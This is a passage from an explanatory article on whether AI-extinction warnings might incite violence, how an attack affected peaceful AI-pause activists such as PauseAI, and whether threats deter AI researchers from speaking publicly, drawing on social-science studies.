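The experiments don't directly test Weiss-Blatt's claim or Abrams's. To test them, researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning about AI extinction, an equally alarming article about another subject, or a neutral text, then ask whether violence against AI executives is ever justified. Half of the warnings could include a sentence condemning violence, to show whether such statements help. Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was the message least likely to mobilise people, so the average effect might well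 be close to zero, though the warnings could still have a dangerous effect on a few people.

### What the attack does to the argument

Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that social movements often produce a radical flank, and that its outbursts can make the moderates more credible. Experiments partly support him. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg told participants about animal rights and climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison.

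Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, fears the opposite, that violence will discredit a peaceful movement. He may be right in this case. Comparison with radicals helps moderates only if the public can tell the two apart, and politicians who call everybody a doomer make that harder. When the attack happened, PauseAI US's director, Holly Elmore, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She had to spend her time answering questions about a man she had never known to be a member of her group.

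Lubrano thinks that treating peaceful critics as a security threat would also be dangerous, because people who feel ignored may turn to those who propose violence. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century after, he says, nobody listened to their complaints. One example doesn't prove that ignoring peaceful critics leads to violence, but listening to them is worthwhile even if it prevents no attacks.

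### Are researchers afraid to speak?

No published study appears to have measured whether threats make AI researchers less willing to speak in public. The nearest evidence is a 2021 survey by the journal *Nature* of 321 scientists who had talked to the media about COVID-19, 15% of whom said they had received death threats. The scientists who were attacked most often were also the most likely to say the experience had greatly affected their willingness to give interviews. The respondents were volunteers, so the true rates could be lower.

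AI researchers kept speaking publicly after April. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the letter on pacing research, and in September Jacob Coxon and several former colleagues discussed extinction under their own names. But these examples don't show how many people decided not to speak. A junior researcher might have declined an interview because of the attack, or a critic inside a company might have kept quiet for fear that colleagues would call the criticism incitement, and neither would have left a public trace.
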